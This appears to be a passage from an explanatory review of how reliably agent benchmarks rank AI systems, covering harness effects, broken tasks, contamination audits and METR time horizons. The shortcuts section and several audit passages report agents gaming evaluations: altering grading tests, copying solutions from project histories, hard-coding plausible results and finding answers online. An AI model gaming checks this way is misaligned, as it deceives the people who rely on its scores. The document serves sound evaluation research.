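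Hardy and colleagues also estimated inter-harness reliability, which measures how closely two harnesses' rankings of the same models on the same tasks match. It ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Large exceptions can occur even when reliability is high. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled its score on CORE-Bench Hard when it was moved to Claude Code.

The model figures appear to be calculated for each model running in a single harness. With many tasks, the agreement between two harnesses should equal the reliability of a ranking from one of them, and on Online-Mind2Web the two figures are almost the same (0.151 and 0.153). The variance estimates for the other benchmarks are also consistent with this interpretation. Extra harnesses should therefore raise reliability by the same formula as repeated runs, k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r), where k is now the number of harnesses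 and r is the figure in the last column. With unlimited tasks, a second harness would raise reliability on SWE-bench Verified Mini from 0.55 to 0.71, and reaching 0.80 would take 4 harnesses on that benchmark, 9 on GAIA and 23 on Online-Mind2Web.

Harnesses also affected which tasks an agent solved. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depended more on the harness than on the model. Two harnesses can therefore have similar average scores but succeed on different tasks, which matters to a user whose work resembles only some of the benchmark's tasks.

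The high figure for SciCode, a test of research programming, needs a caveat because no model solved more than 6 of its 65 tasks (under 10%). The analysis uses log-odds, where the step from 1% to 5% is larger than the step from 50% to 80%, so models with very low scores can still differ clearly. For raw success rates, the paper's variance estimates give a reliability of only about 0.43.

A reliable ranking doesn't make the scores reliable. If a developer will deploy only agents that score above 70%, an easier set of tasks or a better harness can lift a model over the threshold without changing its rank. Tavakol and Brennan distinguish relative error, which affects only the order, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that affect all models equally. On HAL, absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and their reliability was close to zero on several.

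### More tasks, more harnesses or more benchmarks

A researcher who wants to rank models on agent tasks in general has another source of error to consider, because some models do especially well on particular benchmarks. More tasks from the same benchmark can't average this out. For b benchmarks with t tasks each, the error becomes

V_MB/b + V_MH/h + V_MBH/(b·h) + V_MT/(b·t) + V_E/(b·t·h)

where V_MB is the model-by-benchmark variance and V_MBH covers fits between a model and a harness that occur only on one benchmark.

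Hardy and colleagues calculated that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. This corresponds to a rise from 73% to 83% in the share of pairs ranked in the right order. Their average estimates for HAL are roughly V_M = 0.61, V_MB = 0.27, V_MH = 0.13, V_MBH = 0.30 and V_MT = 0.77. Putting these into the formula shows what harnesses would add. Every cell in the table uses 450 attempts per model.

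| Harnesses | One benchmark | Nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

Going from one benchmark to nine helps more than going from one harness to five, and doing both helps most. The calculation leaves out the work of setting up another benchmark or connecting another harness, and it assumes the researcher cares about all nine kinds of task. For someone choosing a model to fix bugs, unusual strength in coding is worth measuring, and averaging coding scores with those for web browsing and customer service would hide it.

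Spreading a small number of tasks across several benchmarks can also save money. The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. When they drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random 500 times, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking. The top model was the same in 83% of the draws, and models moved by an average of four places. Shi and colleagues found that three representative tasks per benchmark reproduced the ranking of their 16 systems with an average correlation of 0.92, although the correlation was 0.75 for CyberGym, which has more varied tasks. Both tests kept the harnesses the same, so they show only how many tasks an evaluator could drop while keeping a similar ranking.

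Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard lowered the pooled reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark, and kept it below about 0.67. Much of that benchmark's ability to distinguish models came from runs in one harness, CORE-Agent. A second analysis, using tasks from the Harbor-Index collection, also favored breadth, but it included only three to eight tasks from each of 13 benchmarks.

### Agreement with outside benchmarks

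If the pooled estimates capture lasting differences between models, their rankings should match those from other tests. Hardy and colleagues compared the estimates with four outside benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Because SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench overlap with HAL, they recalculated the estimates without the matching HAL benchmark before each of those comparisons.

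| Outside benchmark | Models | Plain average of HAL scores | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The pooled estimate agreed better in all four cases, with average agreement of 0.79 against 0.46. But six models give only 15 pairs to compare, and all four 95% intervals for the improvement include zero.

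The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of allowing for harnesses from the effect of correcting for benchmark difficulty, which might produce much of the improvement by itself. Only nine of the 54 models ran on all nine HAL benchmarks, so a model can have a higher plain average just because it ran on easier ones.

### Whether the tested harnesses represent the rest

HAL has only two or three harnesses per benchmark, and many combinations are missing. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, 13 models produced 14 model-harness pairs, so only one model ran in both harnesses. The data can hardly separate a good model from one that suits its harness, and the reliability of 0.375 depends heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions. Eleven of the 13 harnesses ran on a single benchmark, so the pooled analysis relies on HAL Generalist, which ran on eight, to connect the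 other harnesses. HAL Generalist is also the harness in which o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than in SWE-agent.

The estimates are correspondingly uncertain. The 95% interval for agreement between harnesses runs from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. These intervals don't overlap, so the two benchmarks probably differ, but the order of the benchmarks between them is much less certain. In the pooled analysis, the standard deviation behind V_MH could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.61. With the other estimates held at their averages, the reliability for nine benchmarks and one harness, estimated at 0.75, would rise to 0.89 at the low end of that range and fall to 0.58 at the high end.

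More data of the same kind would narrow these intervals, but the calculation also assumes that the tested harnesses are like the ones people might use. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, a study of creativity tests, states this assumption for human raters, who must be an interchangeable random sample from an unlimited pool. Nobody sampled HAL's harnesses this way. Most benchmarks pair a general-purpose harness with one built for that benchmark, and results from two such different designs may differ more than results from two commercial coding products would. They may also differ less from each other than a new kind of harness's results would differ from either.

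*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how much this choice can matter when language models act as judges. Judges play the same role in the formula as harnesses, so adding questions can't remove a judge's preference for particular systems. On MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, a single judge could reach a reliability of at most 0.600 when the pool had nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With only the six current models in the pool, the limit was 0.798, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.80 on 30 questions fell from 25 to 5. The limit rose to 0.986 when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, but this introduced a bias toward the answer shown first.

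Harness-Bench, by Yao and colleagues, tests every model in every harness, so it shows how well agent rankings carry from one harness to another. Kimi-K3 ranks ninth of ten models in Claude Code and joint third in OpenCode, while GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second in Claude Code and seventh in OpenCode. Among the eight models with similar averages, a ranking on these tasks from one harness has a reliability of about 0.33. Using two harnesses would raise it to 0.50, and reaching 0.80 would take eight. Some of the disagreement between harnesses is ordinary variation between runs.

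Adding the much weaker Gemma-4-31B to those eight models raises the one-harness figure from 0.33 to 0.77, with the same harnesses and tasks. A single weak model changed the variance shares too. The nine models on Harbor-Index also had widely spread scores, from 2% to 28%, and ranked in nearly the same order in both harnesses. Hardy and colleagues recommend re-estimating reliability whenever the set of models changes, because a benchmark that ranked a mixed group well may be unable to separate next year's leading models.

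## Whether the tasks and graders measure what they claim

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A ranking of agents can stay the same across reruns, tasks and harnesses and still reflect the wrong ability. For example, if a customer-service benchmark gives credit for doing nothing, a passive agent will score well every time.

### Passing without the ability, failing despite it

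*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a benchmark to measure what it claims. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. When either condition fails, an agent may pass without the ability or fail despite having it.

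Both errors can come from the task statement, the environment or the grader. The table shows some invented faults in the SymPy task from the first section, where the agent has to repair the function `kernS`.

| Source of the fault | Agent passes without the ability | Agent fails despite the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | The issue text contains the corrected line | The text omits a requirement that the tests check |
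| Environment | The project's history contains the published fix | A library that the project needs is missing |
| Grader | The tests try only the one input quoted in the issue | The tests demand a helper function with a particular name |

Let s be the share of tasks that an agent has the ability to solve, r the share of those that it fails because of a fault, and a the share of the other tasks that it passes because of a fault. Then

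pass rate = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

Suppose an agent truly solves s = 60% of tasks, and the grader rejects r = 10% of correct solutions and accepts a = 15% of incorrect ones. The pass rate is then 54% + 6% = 60%, which matches the true rate only because the two kinds of error happen to cancel. If two agents have the same r and a, the measured gap between them is (1 − r − a) times the real one, so a real lead of 8 points would shrink to 6. If r and a differ between the agents, the weaker agent may score higher.

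### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 well-known benchmarks and earlier reports of faults. Its questions about tasks include whether old data remains in the environment between tasks, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether a reference program can solve each task. The questions about outcomes depend on the grader. For text matching, developers should check that an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer. They should verify unit tests and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If a model acts as judge, they should have evidence that it agrees with people. The last part covers what developers should report, such as known weaknesses, statistical uncertainty and baselines.

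They then assessed ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA and tau-bench. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

The clearest example of a grader that doesn't measure what it is meant to is in tau-bench's airline tasks. In some of these tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, so a program that returns only empty replies scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

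The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the impossible requests, since passing them all would have given it 38%. Its score doesn't show whether all, some or none of its successes were on impossible requests. Separate scores for possible and impossible requests would show this.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated the effect of faults in other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
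| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | Agents could alter the tests that graded them | 100% possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests varied the input values but not their shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (tasks on copies of websites) | Text matching ignored irrelevant extra content, and a model acting as judge accepted empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
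| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites had changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

These figures measure different things, so they are not comparable. The SWE-Lancer figure is what an agent could score by exploiting the fault, and is not evidence that any published agent did so. The KernelBench figure comes from rechecking programs that an existing system had written. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 browser tasks (28%) had broken, so an agent's score on those 46 tasks would fall by 28 points only if it could otherwise have solved all 13.

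The checklist can also help before a benchmark is released. Zhu and colleagues applied it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points. One of the benchmark's graders had counted an attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark whose developers followed the same checklist. The agent that tries to improve a scientific model cannot access the final test data. A separate agent calculates the score with standard code, and a third reads each trajectory for signs of gaming. Earlier trials without these protections exposed several shortcuts. The developers acknowledge that they still lack a comparison with human researchers.

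### Why the hardest tasks are often broken

A broken task tends to look hard because every agent fails it. To find such tasks among the 6,627 in the Harbor study, Shi and colleagues first selected the 1,311 that three leading models had solved in at most a third of 18 attempts. A program based on Gemini 3 Flash then checked whether each task's tests matched its instructions, and whether the difficulty came from the work itself or from details such as unstated rounding rules. The remaining 307 tasks went to 14 human reviewers. Across more than 30 benchmarks, the human audit rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

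GAIA2 tests agents in a simulated world where events occur while they work. In all four GAIA2 tasks that reached the reviewers, the events the grader was waiting for never occurred, so every attempt timed out. The fault was in Harbor's adapter, which converts the benchmark to Harbor's format, so the original GAIA2 may not have it. In a task from CRUST-Bench, where agents translate programs into Rust, the grader required a fixed set of function definitions written by hand, so it rejected correct translations that organized the program differently.

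The one-third figure applies to the hardest tasks, not to benchmarks as a whole. Suppose 5 tasks in 100 are broken and impossible to pass, and a tenth of the other 95 are very hard. The hardest group then contains 5 broken tasks and 9.5 sound ones, so about a third of it is broken even though 95% of the benchmark is sound. As agents solve more of the sound tasks, broken ones make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

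Shi and colleagues built Harbor-Index, a set of 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks, by repairing or dropping faulty tasks in repeated rounds. They looked for wrong passes as well as wrong failures. The best of the 18 agent systems they tested, GPT-5.5 in Codex, solved 28.0% of the tasks. Scores are low partly because the researchers kept only tasks that earlier leading models usually failed. They also tightened the time limits, and 453 attempts timed out with no answer, so the index measures speed as well as the ability to do the work.

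### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI also selected tasks based on failures, choosing 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue did not specify. In 26, they checked for functions that were not requested in the issue.

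For example, one task is to make the code-checking tool Pylint read Python's type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description does not mention, so a working solution without a function of that name fails. In a SymPy task, the tests check for fixes to three problems that the original developers fixed in one change, but the task description covers only one of them.

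The top model on Vals AI's September 2026 leaderboard scored 97.0%, though the highest possible score would be 83.6% if those 82 faulty tasks were impossible to pass. It failed only 15 tasks, so unless the tests had changed, it passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. A model might pass such a task by guessing what the tests require from the project's conventions, or by remembering the answer.

A benchmark is contaminated if its tasks or solutions were in a model's training data. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

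OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one issue from a short extract of it. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of an issue and its fix from only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

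This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the solutions, but it does not show how many points contamination added to their scores. OpenAI reports that models do better on tasks they have seen, but does not estimate how much better. Contamination is also hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge, since an experienced Django programmer might remember `edit_only` too.

Because the audit started from failures, it was unlikely to find tasks whose tests were too weak. Zhu and colleagues cite another analysis that found agents could pass 5.2% of the Verified tasks without a correct patch. They report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

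In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of those broken, while a panel of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken.

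The Pro audit found tests that were too strict, prompts that were vague or misleading, and tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers named the last of these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

### Shortcuts and missing holdouts

An agent takes a shortcut when it passes a task by a method that would not work outside the test. A shortcut may be visible in the agent's trajectory even though the pass rate doesn't reveal it. For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search 1,634 trajectories from three benchmarks and checked a sample of the results by hand. On the web research tasks in AssistantBench, some agents guessed from common patterns when they should have searched, and in eight cases an agent found the benchmark's answers online. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, several agents wrote plausible results into their programs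 without computing them.

Harnesses can leak answers too. One harness in tau-bench's official code contained real benchmark tasks among its worked examples. The HAL team discovered this only after paying for a full set of runs, which it then had to discard. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories on SWE-bench Pro, and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings. In Cursor's tests, blocking access to such solutions lowered Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score by 14 points.

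Pass rates can also hide differences between failures. An agent scores zero whether it reports that it can't find an answer or leaks a customer's card number while looking for one. In the HAL trajectories, some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card.

The usual protection against shortcuts is a holdout, test material that developers do not see while they build their systems. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general the claimed ability, the more the holdout must differ from the public material. They checked 33 agent benchmarks against this rule.

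| What the benchmark claims to measure | What developers should hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples from changed conditions | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one field, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
| Tasks in any field | Whole fields | 0 of 3 |

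Only 8 of the 33 benchmarks had a suitable holdout, and Kapoor and colleagues included in that count benchmarks whose developers only planned to create one. Seventeen had no holdout and no indication that one was planned. Missing holdouts are a bigger problem for agents than for models alone, because a developer can write knowledge of the test into the harness. In principle, a harness with a table of answers could score 100% on many benchmarks.

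The web agent STeP shows a milder form of this. In 2024 it led WebArena with 35.8%, more than 10 points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. For example, to open a user's profile on WebArena's copy of Reddit, STeP added a fixed ending to the web address. That would stop working if the site changed its addresses, and it wouldn't help on an unfamiliar site. The design was sensible for STeP's developers, who had set out to handle tasks known in advance, but the score could have misled someone choosing an agent for other websites.

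Held-out tasks work best when they stay secret, but secrecy makes their faults harder to find. The audits of Harbor and SWE-bench depended on reviewers reading the tasks, tests and solutions.

### Whether benchmark tasks resemble real work

A benchmark may grade its tasks correctly and still provide little information about the jobs people do. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, to O*NET, a US government database of occupations and work activities. They used GPT-5 to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to job families and activities. Two people checked 90 of the matches, and agreement was around 90%.

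The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Work in several other fields is done mostly on computers but rarely appears in benchmarks.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks also concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and mostly leave out dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers choose work that is easy to describe and check. They grant that better software skills can help in other fields, because so many of them use software.

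This imbalance matters when someone uses coding scores to predict how agents will perform in offices or law firms, though a coding benchmark can still be a valid test of coding. Even a task drawn from the relevant job may represent only a small part of that job. In the sample, 27.0% of tasks required a single skill, and only 8.5% drew on more than three fields.

Coverage also depends on how researchers match benchmarks to work activities. The benchmarks in the study cover 35 of O*NET's 41 general work activities (85.4%). *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) looked at 452 benchmarks, including many for models without harnesses, and found that they covered only 24 activities. The other 17 are physical or managerial. Its matching can be generous too, as it lists 21 benchmarks under "Assisting and Caring for Others", including several versions of the multiple-choice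 exam MMLU and a translation test.

Benchmarks can also underestimate how useful agents are, because most test them without human help. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which simple feedback from people raised GPT-4's success on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

### Real gains and apparent ones

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents' failures and benchmark faults, and still found substantial, credible progress in choosing a tool for a single request, in short web tasks and in narrowly defined coding. On WebArena, for example, the best reported score rose from about 14% to 61.7% in about 18 months; people score about 78%. The grading faults Zhu and colleagues found in WebArena are far too small to explain that rise. But the 61.7% came from a specialized harness, and WebArena has no held-out websites, so it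 is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to other sites.

Broken tasks can't explain all of the reported gain on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or from about 170 solved tasks to 587. Excluding the 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken leaves 482. The gain on those 482 would be smallest if they included all 170 of the earlier agent's successes and the later agent passed every broken task. Even then, the pass rate on the remaining tasks would have risen from 35% (170/482) to 70% (338/482).

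Broken tasks therefore can't explain most of the rise. Copied solutions and contamination could still account for part of it, since both can affect tasks with sound tests. Opus 4.8 Max lost 14 points in Cursor's restricted test, which is a large effect but much smaller than 35 points.

The last gains on SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI's audit are much less secure. They came to six points, or 30 tasks, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. There were therefore enough faulty tasks to account for the whole gain. Some of it may still be real, because earlier models may have passed some of the same tasks.

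The formula at the start of this section shows how a benchmark's faults can make scores rise when ability hasn't improved. Suppose an agent is able to solve 90% of tasks but fails 16% of those because of unstated requirements, so it scores 75.6%. If a newer model with the same ability has memorized most of the requirements and fails only 4%, it scores 86.4%. Agents that get better at finding shortcuts would also score higher, because a would increase. Shi and colleagues expect stronger agents to find loopholes that current ones miss.

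Correcting a fault in a task or grader can also raise a score, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. The earlier score had understated what the agent could do, and the agent itself had not improved.

Faults in a benchmark can also hide progress. If 16% of tasks are impossible to pass, an agent that improves from solving 80% of the sound tasks to solving all of them raises its score only from 67% to 84%, and the score can go no higher. A flat score near that ceiling may mean that agents have stopped improving or that they already pass every task that can be passed. To find out which, evaluators have to read the remaining failures. If they have kept the patches from older agents, they can also grade old and new patches with the same corrected grader, so that a change in grading is not counted as a change in ability.

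## Measures proposed for tracking progress over time

Regrading old patches lets evaluators compare agents from different years on one benchmark, but only until agents solve nearly every task. Following progress for longer requires a measure that carries over from one set of tasks to the next. The best-known proposal expresses ability as a length of time. Researchers have also proposed combining many benchmarks into a single score, profiling abilities separately, and measuring how dependably an agent repeats its successes.

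### Task length as a unit of ability

METR rates a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Forecasters rely heavily on this measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The horizon reflects the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

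METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, add details from a reanalysis of the data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Contractors with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's value.
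2. METR chooses a harness for the model on a small development set, then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set.
3. Programs and people look for successes that came from cheating, and reviewers correct those scores.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve is

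ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

The slope β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, a four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. An 80% chance requires log-odds of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Reaching that takes 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 halvings of the 60-minute task length, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

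| Human time | Success with a 60-minute horizon | Success with a 4-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 8% | 23% |

By the same formula, the first agent's 99% horizon would be about 18 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would take many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

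The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the model may solve many of those tasks either every time or never. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third in every run, failed about a third in every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If the curve described each task's chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%.

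### The 2026 estimates and revisions

GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and by the end of 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, and soon considered that forecast much too conservative. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the agent solves most of the tasks and few of them are long enough to show where it begins to fail.

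At 80% success, the horizons are much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarizes a May 2026 report in which METR put the best public agents at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. The ratio of 8 corresponds to a slope of about 0.46. METR also found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Without checking, an agent that legitimately solved 42% of such tasks would have seemed to solve 50%.

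Also in May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds more open-ended tasks and others estimated to take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks extend the scale, but timing people on them is expensive, so the new part of the scale probably depends more on estimates than the old part.

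Changing the tasks can change the measured trend. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised annual growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The new doubling time lies just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, so the two estimates are compatible, but extending both trends for two years would give horizons that differ by a factor of more than two. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had affected the measurements.

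Estimates of how long tasks take people are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

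The trend holds up better than the individual values because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length is more serious. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the others, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

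### How much of a horizon belongs to the model

METR names its results after models, but a time horizon measures an agent system, meaning the model together with its harness. During the development stage, METR picks from several harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and a simple ReAct-style loop, and adjusts the setup to remove spurious failures. This gives each model a fair test, but it also means that part of the rise in time horizons since 2023 may come from better harnesses.

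Ge and colleagues estimate that switching from Terminus-2 to ForgeCode adds 1.26 logits, which suggests how large that part could be. If the gain were the same on METR's tasks and the slope were 0.6, the horizon would double 1.26/0.6 = 2.1 times, from one hour to more than four. At 131 days per doubling, that equals about nine months of progress. METR's tasks are different and its harnesses may differ less in quality, so the real effect could be much smaller. To measure it, METR would have to run old and new models in the same harnesses.

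### Where human time is a poor guide to difficulty

The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from the results of all 26 models and comparing the estimates with human times. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range of human times but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

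Replacing the straight line with a flexible curve improved predictions of held-out results on all 12 accuracy measures. The results changed most for GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models. But the longest tasks in the data take about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that.

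Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also produced an ability score for each model that doesn't use human completion times. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks but less accurate when read in minutes and hours.

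In other kinds of work, human time can also be a poor predictor of AI success. METR found a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and a team led by Matthias Mertens found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even within software, METR's tasks are unusually clean, with full instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the times had no previous knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. In follow-up work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

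### One score for general ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. Like the ability scores above, it comes from item response theory. Nguyen and Fithian note that its designers did not tie it to an outside quantity such as human time. The index can therefore include benchmarks for which nobody has timed people.

The simplest version of this method shows how benchmarks from different years can share a scale:

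ln(score / (1 − score)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark

Suppose an old model scored 50% on benchmark X, and a newer model scores 95% on X and 30% on the harder benchmark Y. The newer model's ability is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 units above the difficulty of X. The difficulty of Y is about 0.85 units above the newer model's ability, which puts it about 3.8 units above X. The equation then predicts that the old model, which was never tested on Y, would have scored about 2% on it. This prediction is valid only if both benchmarks depend on the same ability and the newer model had not seen the answers to either.

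The scale has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty score leaves all the predictions unchanged. The size of a unit is also set by convention. Such an index can show that progress sped up or slowed down relative to its own scale, but not what a five-point gain allows an agent to do.

Some forecasters convert index values into time horizons to get around this, but the result can be misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such conversions with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap was expected, since METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and a constant gap would not change the growth rate. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from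 June to October than the conversions implied, which is a stronger objection to using either measure to forecast real work.

An index gives each model a single number, which includes any contribution from the harness. This matters little for exam questions that a model answers directly. On agent benchmarks, a developer who submits a new model with a better harness will get a larger increase in the index than the improvement in the model alone would produce.

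### Whether the common factor is an ability

A single score makes sense only if benchmarks rank systems in largely the same order. They did in the Harbor study, where the main factor accounted for 67% of the variation in scores across 54 benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks were equally correlated, that correlation would be about 0.66.

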